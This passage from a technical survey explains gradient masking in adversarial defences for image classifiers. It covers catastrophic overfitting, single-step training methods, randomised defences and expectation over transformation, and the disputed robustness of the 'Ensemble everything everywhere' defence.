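| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the trained network and computed the perturbation on Inception v4 did better than one who used the network's own gradient at the image, which is enough to establish gradient masking.

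The attack in the last row moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half of the budget to follow it. On the trained network, this single-gradient attack beat one that used two gradients. A random first move was more useful there than a first move along the gradient. On the ordinary network, the two-gradient attack did better.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself weaker, and had not simply taught the network to recognise one kind of perturbation.

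Ensemble adversarial training reduces the network's influence on the attacks used to train it by computing some of the perturbations on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, and a single-step attack now reached 13% to 18% of the loss that the iterative attack found. The method reduced the masking, but a white-box attacker who began with a random step still succeeded about as often as before, so the network was not robust to attacks computed from its own gradients.

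### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also start out robust and then move to the degenerate minimum partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter described this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in 2020. At first, accuracy is similar under FGSM and PGD. Then, usually within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't fall, so a researcher who monitors only that and accuracy under FGSM sees an improvement.

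*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) compares networks trained in several ways. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results. TRADES is a form of multi-step adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, and SEAT is the method the paper proposes.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
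| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| FGSM with random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 56.1% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |

The first row shows the completed collapse. *SORA* varied the step length along a fixed direction in a network that had collapsed during FGSM training. Accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but was high for a step of 6/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at particular distances along the line, including the one used in training, but was wrong in between. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting.

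It also describes how training bends the loss surface into the parabola shown above. Early in training, the surface is nearly straight around the image. A few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to wrap around the image and its FGSM version. The loss rises in the region between them, though the model still classifies that region correctly. Then the model begins to misclassify points there, and PGD finds them.

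### Why the collapse is so sudden

One explanation is that the attack always moves the same distance, so training checks the loss only at that distance and does nothing to keep it low in between. Another is that once the surface begins to bend, some FGSM images have a lower loss than the original images. Training on these images, called abnormal adversarial examples, tends to bend the surface further, which produces more of them. That feedback would explain both why the collapse is so fast and why most single-step methods don't recover from it.

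Li and Yu tracked how far the surface departs from a straight line with

$$\xi = \big\lvert L(\delta) - L(0) - \delta \cdot \nabla L(0) \big\rvert,$$

where $\delta$ is the FGSM perturbation. In FGSM training this error jumped at the moment when accuracy under PGD collapsed. In TRADES it stayed negligible throughout. The timing doesn't show that the bend causes the collapse, since both could follow from something else. The better evidence is that penalties which keep the surface straight also prevent the collapse in many experiments.

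### Noise, alignment and linearity

The remedy that needs the least computation is to add random noise to the image before the FGSM step. The step then starts and ends at different points each time, so classifying a single point correctly isn't enough to defeat it. The second row of the table shows that this can work without extra computation, but it isn't reliable. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on their own random-step attack. Its accuracy was over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Their random step always had the same size, which may have left too little variety. A later method, N-FGSM, uses larger noise and does not clip the result back into the box.

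Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, acts directly on the loss surface by adding a penalty when the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box have different directions. Training then has to differentiate a quantity that contains gradients, which is the main reason this method needs more computation in the table.

SEAT adds a penalty on the linearity error $\xi$ to both the loss that the training attack maximizes and the loss that training minimizes by adjusting the weights. The attack therefore moves toward points where the straight-line prediction fails. The version in the table also uses flooding, which stops the training loss from falling below a small fixed value.

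Unlike the ELLE penalty, $\xi$ includes the gradient at the image. The one-pixel ripple from earlier has a slope of 11 at zero. Extending that slope over the whole budget gives a rise of 0.345, but the actual rise is 0.031, so the linearity error is 0.314. This error hardly changes if the ripple's amplitude is a hundred times smaller and its frequency a hundred times higher. SEAT can therefore detect a misleading slope that ELLE would miss, but only at the image itself.

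In the table, SEAT beats TRADES by 1.9 percentage points under PGD but trails it by 0.6 points under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks is 5.1 points for SEAT and 0.5 for 7-step PGD training, so some of SEAT's advantage under PGD probably comes from a loss surface that is slightly harder for PGD to climb. SEAT does save time. Thirty epochs take 45 minutes, compared with 22 hours for 100 epochs of TRADES, although part of that difference comes from the number of epochs.

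### Adjusting the step to the curvature

The 2026 paper *SORA* adds a warning signal and a training method, both of which use gradients that single-step training computes anyway. The signal, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients with respect to the pixels: the one that the attack uses at its starting point, and the one at the adversarial example, which comes almost free when training updates the weights. For a short step of length $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$,

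$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\lVert (Hv)_{\perp g}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

where the subscript keeps only the part of $Hv$ at right angles to $g$. The signal therefore measures how much the gradient turns during the step.

In one FGSM training run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. The gap of about 50 updates is enough time to intervene. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, although the paper presents PertAlign as earlier than existing indicators. ELLE's measure and the share of abnormal examples reacted later. PertAlign's clear advantage over gradient alignment in this run was that it took less computation.

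A cosine doesn't register a gradient that shrinks without turning, so the training method uses a different ratio. Let $p$ be the signs of the first gradient $g$, and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The slope along the step starts at $p \cdot g = \lVert g\rVert_1$ and ends at $p \cdot g'$. On a parabola the slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\lVert g\rVert_1}.$$

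In the parabola above, the slope goes from 12 to −12 over the full step, so the ratio is −1. The formula then gives half the step, which reaches the peak. SORA puts a constant, 0.02, in the numerator and caps the result at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a ratio above about 0.68 gives the longest step, 16/255, and a ratio of zero gives about 5/255. The method applies a running average of the ratio over earlier batches to the next batch, which assumes the loss surfaces for the whole dataset bend at about the same time. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

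On CIFAR-10 the method chose the longest step for nearly the whole of training. It kept readjusting on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many single-step methods fail. Accuracy on PathMNIST and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 labels, was as follows:

| Training | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
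| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER (penalizes abnormal examples) | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The researchers ran the other methods with one fixed configuration from earlier work, which puts a method that needs tuning at a disadvantage. They report that they also searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

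Their ablation, which removed one component at a time, supports only half of their explanation. On PathMNIST, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adaptive step size, but only to 45.35% without the random step lengths. This accuracy seems to depend mostly on adapting the step size to curvature and very little on varying it randomly.

### Label smoothing and logit pairing

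The training loss can also shape the surface near the training images, even when no weak attack is involved. Label smoothing lowers the correct label's target from 1 and divides the difference equally among the wrong labels. With ten labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.9 for the correct label and 1/90 for each of the others. If a network fits these targets exactly, its logit for the correct label is higher than each of the others by $\log 81$, or about 4.4.

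This lead is far too small to make 32-bit arithmetic fail, but an attacker can still get a zero gradient. The gradient of the training loss with respect to each logit is the label's predicted probability minus its target. When the model fits an image perfectly, the two are equal for every label, so an attacker who reuses that loss gets no direction for changing the image.

Switching to ordinary cross-entropy gives

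$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{i \ne y}\nabla_x(z_i - z_y).$$

The nine wrong labels have equal weight, including those that no small perturbation could produce. If the gradients for these labels point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the attack lowers the correct logit without raising any particular wrong one. Real networks don't fit their targets perfectly on test images, so the effect is weaker in practice. An attacker can avoid it by using the margin loss or by targeting each wrong label in turn.

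Logit pairing adds a penalty on the difference between the logits of two images, $\lambda\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2$. In clean logit pairing, $x$ and $x'$ are two randomly chosen training images, often with different labels, so the penalty pulls all logits towards each other. Logit squeezing penalizes the size of the logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing both make the loss less sensitive around the training images without moving the decision boundary away from them. In adversarial logit pairing, $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$, so training can again reach a degenerate minimum, where the network shrinks the penalty by making the attack produce harmless images.

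Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed clean logit pairing, adversarial logit pairing and logit squeezing in 2018. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing under targeted PGD. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the same defense and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues then found that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing only made adversarial examples harder to find, while adversarial logit pairing gave some real robustness, though much less than claimed.

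### A front end that misleads fifty steps

The Inception network that resisted one gradient step was much weaker against two, but multi-step training can also produce a loss surface that misleads multi-step attacks, as Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained only the denoiser on PGD examples, with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$ for at most one epoch. The denoiser is convolutional and fully differentiable, and has a skip connection from its input to its output, which normally helps gradients to flow.

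The tests used 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 200 ImageNet images at 4/255. Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, changes random square patches of the image and uses only the model's output scores.

| Attack on a classifier with the front end | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 97% | 70% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 96% | 68% |
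| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 85% | 28% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| BPDA, identity for the front end | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced all three classifiers to about 0% accuracy. The front end barely changes the image, so BPDA with an identity backward pass succeeds almost every time. AutoAttack as a whole exposes these models because it includes Square Attack, though it can fail on other models.

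Numerical failure doesn't explain the result. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients on a larger ResNet and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the gradient values were below 0.01 in size, with or without the front end. The front end did produce more extreme values at both ends, by one or two orders of magnitude.

They did not identify the mechanism, but the ripple suggests one. Write the front end as $f(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r$ is a small correction. The gradient that reaches the pixels is

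$$\big(I + J_r(x)\big)^\top \nabla F\big|_{f(x)},$$

where $J_r$ is the matrix of slopes of $r$ and $F$ is the loss of the frozen classifier. Like the ripple, $r$ can be small while its slopes are large enough to drown out the useful gradient that comes through the skip connection. The extreme values are consistent with this.

The training recipe also makes such an outcome plausible. The classifier is frozen, so its weak points remain, and the tiny learning rate keeps the front end from changing images much. The front end can therefore do little to remove adversarial examples, but it can still lower the training loss by steering PGD in the wrong direction. That would be a degenerate minimum of training against a multi-step attack.

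The overestimate was harder to see when the front end was combined with a classifier that was itself robust. When the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, the combination kept 92.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 41.0% after Square Attack. A transfer attack, using examples computed on the classifier without its front end, left 15.2%. The standard AutoAttack evaluation would therefore have given nearly three times the accuracy that the transfer attack left.

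### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, changed neither the architecture nor the images, only the way the classifier learns. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives rewards. Here the action is a label, and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Half the time the model picks a label uniformly at random, and otherwise it samples from its own probabilities $p$. The loss for one image is

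$$-\log p_a \cdot \mathbf{1}[a = y],$$

where $a$ is the label it picked.

This resembles ordinary training. When the pick is correct, the loss is exactly cross-entropy, and when it is wrong, the image contributes nothing, so each update is a cross-entropy update on a random subset of the batch. With ten labels, the chance of a correct pick is $0.05 + 0.5\,p_y$, so an image that the model already gets right with confidence counts up to eleven times as often as one it gets badly wrong.

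The paper compares a six-layer convolutional network trained this way with one trained normally on CIFAR-10. Euclidean budgets limit the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 2 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
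| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Examples computed on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The main claim rests on the third row, which Zou and colleagues explain by the networks' gradients. The average gradient length over the dataset was 1.95 with reinforcement learning and 2.16 with ordinary training. During the PGD attack, it was about 0.1 with reinforcement learning and 0.6 with ordinary training. Successive gradients in the attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network. On the network trained with reinforcement learning it was about −0.2, so each step tended to undo part of the previous one.

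Small gradients can be a sign of robustness. If the gradient were small everywhere in the box, the loss could not rise far on any path, and no attack would succeed. But the measurements cover only the points that PGD visited. The paper's theorem is also limited to PGD's own path, where it uses the gradients to bound the rise in loss. A small gradient does not shorten the step, since both versions of PGD in the study discard the gradient's length and move a fixed distance.

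The paper's results show that gradient masking inflated the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy under Euclidean PGD. The per-pixel attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, left the network with 15.76% accuracy. Perturbations of that size have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so a Euclidean budget of 2 also allows them, and the network's true accuracy at that budget can't be higher than 15.76%. Euclidean PGD left it with 69.05%, so for more than half of the test images, the attack failed to find an adversarial example that existed within its budget. The 55.77% accuracy at a budget of 7 is an overestimate for the same reason.

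The Euclidean attack also looks weak on networks without reinforcement learning. It left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7, and a pretrained one with 67.61%. The researchers attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks. But in tests by Bai and colleagues, 20-step PGD defeated an undefended ResNet-18 almost every time at a much smaller budget, so it is more likely that the attack is failing.

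Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Their stronger claim is that it helps when combined with adversarial training. They trained networks with and without reinforcement learning, in both cases using TRADES with FGSM examples and a budget of 3/255. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 36.27% with reinforcement learning and 24.87% without. Under Square Attack, it was 32.41% with and 19.55% without. Square Attack queries the model and doesn't use gradients, so an advantage of this size is evidence that at least part of the gain is real.

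Masking remains in the combined network. Its accuracy was 48.63% under Euclidean PGD using its own gradients, but 22.56% on examples computed on the ordinary adversarially trained network. The cause of the real gain is uncertain, because reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs and ordinary training for 100. The learning rate in ordinary training also fell to a tenth of its initial value for the last 20 epochs, while the paper gives a single rate for reinforcement learning. To test whether the rewards matter, the ordinary network could be trained for equally long on randomly chosen subsets of each batch, with the same learning rate.

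## Randomised classifiers and surfaces that change at each evaluation

Most of the classifiers described so far always return the same output for the same image, so the attacker works with a fixed loss surface. A randomised classifier makes new random changes at every call, such as adding noise to the pixels, shifting or resizing the image, or switching off some of its units. Two calls with the same image then give different losses and gradients, so a step that raises the loss in one call may lower it in the next.

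### The surface in expectation

Let $\omega$ stand for one draw of all the random choices, and $L(\delta, \omega)$ for the loss under that draw. Each $\omega$ has its own loss surface, and the attacker meets a different one at every call. The average over all draws does not change between calls:

$$\bar L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(\delta, \omega)\big].$$

This expected surface is usually smoother than the surfaces it averages, because their bumps fall in different places and partly cancel. If the model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and the loss always lies between 0 and $B$, then the slope of $\bar L$ in any direction is at most $0.4B/\sigma$, even if the underlying loss has jumps. Randomness with only a few possible outcomes smooths less. If the model picks one of ten transformations, a jump in one of the ten surfaces remains in the average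 at a tenth of its height.

The one-pixel ripple from earlier, $\delta + 0.01\sin(1000\,\delta)$, shows the difference. If the model adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to the pixel, the ripple averages out almost completely and $\bar L$ is a straight line with a slope of 1. The gradient in a single call still varies between −9 and 11, with a standard deviation of about 7, roughly seven times the slope that the attacker needs to estimate.

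### Averaging gradients over draws

Suppose first that there are finitely many draws, with probabilities $P(\omega)$. The expected loss is then a weighted sum, and the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes:

$$\nabla \bar L(\delta) = \nabla \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,L(\delta,\omega) = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,\nabla L(\delta,\omega) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\nabla L(\delta,\omega)\big].$$

The same exchange holds for continuous noise if the loss is Lipschitz for every draw, with one constant for all of them. The attacker can't compute the full average, but can estimate it from $k$ independent calls:

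$$\hat g(\delta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla L(\delta, \omega_i).$$

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues took it from a 2017 paper on adversarial objects designed to fool a classifier from many viewpoints, and used it against the randomised defences at ICLR 2018. The attacker draws new values of $\omega$ at every step and needs to know only how the defence makes its random choices, without predicting them. EOT averages over the model's randomness at one image, whereas the attack on k-WTA averaged over neighbouring images.

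EOT fails if the loss surface for each random draw has jumps. For example, if a model adds noise to a pixel and then rounds the result, the expected loss slopes upwards because raising the pixel makes rounding up more likely. But the gradient is zero in every call, so the average is zero too. The attacker then has to combine EOT with BPDA, as Athalye and colleagues did against the random, non-differentiable transformations of Guo and colleagues.

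### How many draws

Take one pixel whose gradient has an average of $m$ over the draws and a standard deviation of $s$, and suppose that the noise follows a bell curve. Averaging $k$ draws leaves the signal at $m$ and shrinks the noise to $s/\sqrt{k}$, so the estimate has the right sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt{k}}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result when the signal is a tenth of the noise. The last column applies the earlier formula for wrong signs to a step on many such pixels.

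| Draws per step | Right sign | Rise in loss, compared with all signs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

With one draw per step, PGD still gains a little on average at each step, but the budget limits how much those gains can add up. Suppose PGD starts at the original image and moves the pixel by 2/255 per step within a budget of 8/255, and the slope is the same everywhere. With one draw per step, the pixel ends up on average only 26% of the way to the correct edge of the box. With 100 draws, it gets 94% of the way. Cutting the step to 0.5/255 raises the one-draw figure to 65%, because the pixel's position then reflects many more draws. An attacker can therefore average over draws within a step or across many small steps.

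Randomness of this kind increases the computation an attack needs but doesn't remove any adversarial examples. It also interferes with gradient-free attacks, because they compare outputs that change from call to call.

### What counts as fooling a random classifier

A fixed classifier gives the same answer for an image every time, but a randomised one may be right in 60% of calls, so whether an attack has succeeded depends on the rule used to score it. One rule averages accuracy over many calls. Another uses the majority label, the one the model returns most often. A strict rule counts the attack as successful only if all ten out of ten calls are wrong, while a lenient one needs only one wrong call in ten. The table assumes that every wrong call returns the same label.

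| Share of calls that are wrong | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chance that all ten calls are wrong | 0.01% | 0.6% | 35% |
| Chance that at least one of ten is wrong | 99.4% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |

The appropriate rule for deciding whether an attack on a randomised classifier succeeds depends on how the classifier is used. Randomness helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the defender runs the classifier many times on an image and takes a vote, success depends on the majority label.

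EOT maximises the expected loss, which isn't the same as any of these rules. Suppose that one image gets a probability of 0.9 for the correct label in 60% of calls and 0.001 in the rest, while a second gets 0.3 in 60% of calls, with a wrong label ahead, and 0.9 in the rest. The expected cross-entropy is 2.83 for the first image and 0.76 for the second, but only the second has a wrong majority label. Maximising the expected loss selects the first image, because a few calls with a very large loss outweigh many that are narrowly wrong. A loss that stops rising once the label has flipped, such as a capped margin loss, reduces this problem.

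### Two early cases

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning at ICLR 2018. Each time the classifier runs, the method randomly sets some of the outputs in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest to compensate. They tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step, using a gradient computed from a single random draw.

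Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of ten draws at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defence divided by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy was still below 10% at 0.031.

In the other case, Xie and colleagues changed only the image. Their defence for ImageNet resizes each 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives about 12,500 possible patterns of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised the perturbation against a small, fixed set of these patterns and left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images that it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many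 more patterns as "computationally impossible".

That attack was weak because its perturbation fitted a fixed set of patterns and failed on others. EOT draws new patterns at each step, so it doesn't need to go through all 12,500. The accuracy of its gradient estimate depends on how much the gradient varies between patterns and on the number of draws, but hardly at all on how many patterns exist. EOT cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the classifier gave each image the attackers' chosen wrong label in all ten calls.

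These two results settled the question for defences that rely only on a modest amount of randomness. A more recent defence combined randomness with a new way of pooling predictions, and the dispute over it took longer to resolve.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) aimed to build a classifier that resists attack without adversarial training. They started from human vision, where the eye constantly makes small movements, so the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views instead of one still picture.

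Their classifier copies a CIFAR image at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), enlarges the copies back to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. At each call, it also shifts the copies by up to 3 pixels in each direction, slightly changes their contrast and colour, and adds random noise. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 of the pixel range in one place and 0.2 in another. Even the lower figure is about three times the perturbation budget of 8/255.

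The second part is an ensemble built from a single network. Each layer has its own small linear classifier, which predicts the label from that layer alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack aimed only at the final layer succeeds, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predict the correct label. When they attacked an earlier layer instead, that layer's accuracy fell to zero.

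An ordinary ensemble averages its members' logits, so one very confident member can decide the result. CrossMax is an aggregation rule designed to prevent this. It first subtracts each member's largest logit from all of that member's logits. It then subtracts from each label's values the largest value that any member gives to that label. Finally, it takes the median value for each label or, when the members are layers of one network, the third highest. Its designers compare this last step to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, which gives bidders no reason to exaggerate.

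Here is the median version with three members, the last of which an attacker has fooled:

| Member | Logits: cat, dog, truck | After the first step | After the second step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| 2 | 4, 0, 3 | 0, −4, −1 | 0, −2, −1 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 30 | −30, −28, 0 | −30, −26, 0 |
| Result | Mean: 3, 1.7, 11.3 | | Median: 0, −2, −1 |

The mean gives "truck" and CrossMax gives "cat". Raising the third member's logit for "truck" from 30 to 31 changes none of the three medians, so the slope with respect to that logit is zero. The gradient reaches the pixels only through the few logits that supply a median or a maximum, and different members supply these as the image changes. Because medians and maxima are continuous, each switch between members creates a kink, whereas the switching in k-WTA creates jumps. In a network with dozens of layers and a hundred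 labels, kinks can occur in a great many places.

### The reported robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, which runs two gradient attacks and averages gradients over several draws. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 for models without adversarial training. They attacked 1,024 images for the first model and 128 for each of the others.

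| Model | Unaltered | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy listed after both attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ensemble of layers | 76.94% | 64.06% | 44.53% |
| ResNet-152, noisy input only | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| ResNet-152, ensemble of layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three such ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |

The three combined ensembles reached about 72%, the paper's headline result. This was close to the best published result at the time, 73.71%, which had required adversarial training. A single ResNet-152 ensemble reached 53%.

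The last two columns differ by up to 20 percentage points, probably because they count success differently. While AutoAttack runs, it counts an image as broken once the classifier has mislabelled it. The reported accuracy comes from running the attacked images through the network again, with new random choices, which lets it classify some of the images correctly. The lower figure counts lucky draws as successful attacks. The higher one fairly measures accuracy in a single call, but only for the images that the attack happened to keep, and an image that fooled one draw may be far from the worst image in the box.

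Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking very unlikely. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the final ranking step of CrossMax with a plain mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, which they considered too small a drop if the ranking step had been masking gradients. This test can't rule out masking because the simplified model still had the noisy input and both subtractions, and the same attack could have failed on it for the same reasons.

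As further evidence, they followed the gradient for 400 steps from a plain grey image and got a recognisable apple or girl, whereas an ordinary network gives something that looks like noise. They proposed that models with interpretable attacks of this kind will also be robust. The pictures do show that the gradients contain real information once hundreds of noisy steps are added up, which is also the condition under which EOT works.

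### The attack

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the apparent robustness to gradient masking. Their corrected attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to about 11% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Both the randomness and CrossMax can make this defence's loss surface rough. An attacker can separate their effects by using the same random draw for every evaluation, so that any remaining roughness comes from the network and CrossMax. Averaging the loss over many draws instead approximates the smoother surface that EOT optimises over.

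### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack behind this result had exceeded the perturbation budget.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the projection correctly kept the image within 8/255 of that round's starting point. But each round started from the previous round's output, so the box moved with it. If $x^n$ is the image after $n$ rounds, the code enforced

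$$\lVert x^n - x^{n-1}\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{which allows} \qquad \lVert x^n - x^0\rVert_\infty \le n\varepsilon .$$

When Fort reran the code, the largest change to a pixel was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed a change of up to 160/255. One published example had reached 83/255, a plainly visible change. Comparing the final image with the original would have caught the mistake.

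Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack and reported it before the December 2024 NeurIPS conference. Zhang agreed on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called it "an unfortunate mistake" two days later.

### What remained in dispute

Fort then ran an adaptive attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255, on a CIFAR-100 ensemble built on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152. He considered this ensemble much stronger than the model that Zhang and colleagues had attacked, which came from a public demonstration notebook. In his preliminary result, the ensemble's accuracy under attack was above 20%. He concluded that the defence has non-trivial robustness, significantly more than the first version of the attack had suggested.

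The new figure weakens the original claim. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported 46.29% accuracy under attack for a ResNet-152 ensemble on CIFAR-100, so if the new figure is only a little above 20%, Fort's own attack removed more than half of that accuracy. This doesn't contradict the corrected attack, which left about 11% on a different dataset and model.

Fort also questioned whether successful attacks should count. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. He argued that a perturbation of 8/255 can therefore change what people see, and that benchmarks shouldn't automatically count such cases as model failures. This is reasonable for tiny, blurry images, but two examples with a limited choice of answers can't show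 how often people are fooled. His argument also applies to every defence tested at 8/255, so it gives no reason to rank this one above the others.

Zhang and colleagues still concluded that the defence is not robust, and their evidence on CIFAR-10 is strong. The corrected accuracy is far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD training at nearly the same budget. It is also well above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network, which supports Fort's description, "non-trivial". Nobody has published a comparable attack on the three combined ensembles behind the 72% figure, so that number has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

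Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning, and the dispute seems to have ended there. ML Anthology's list of Fort's publications, *Fort, Stanislav*, has two later papers, one on attacks on language-model activations and one on trading computing time for robustness. Neither title mentions this defence or the corrected attack.

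## Averaging over nearby images to smooth the surface

EOT averages over a model's own random choices, so it doesn't help against a fixed classifier with a rough loss surface, which returns the same gradient every time for the same image. The attacker can instead add random noise to the image and average the loss over many noisy copies. This average changes more gradually than the loss itself, and its gradient can reveal a trend that ripples and jumps in the loss hide.

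### The smoothed loss

Let $u$ be a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed loss is

$$L_\sigma(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\delta + u)\big] = \int L(v)\,\varphi_\sigma(v - \delta)\,dv ,$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Mathematicians call this operation the Weierstrass transform.

The integral explains why $L_\sigma$ has a slope everywhere, even if $L$ jumps. The perturbation $\delta$ appears only inside $\varphi_\sigma$, which is smooth. Moving $\delta$ gradually shifts weight from some nearby images to others and leaves their losses alone. Differentiating $\varphi_\sigma$ gives

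$$\nabla L_\sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\delta + u)\,u\big],$$

provided that the loss doesn't grow too fast far from the image. If $L$ is also Lipschitz with constant $K$, the smoothness constant $\beta$ of the averaged surface is at most $0.8K/\sigma$. A wider cloud therefore lets the attacker take longer steps safely.

### Two estimates of its slope

Nobody can compute an integral over 3,072 dimensions exactly, so the attacker draws $m$ noise patterns $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and uses one of two estimates:

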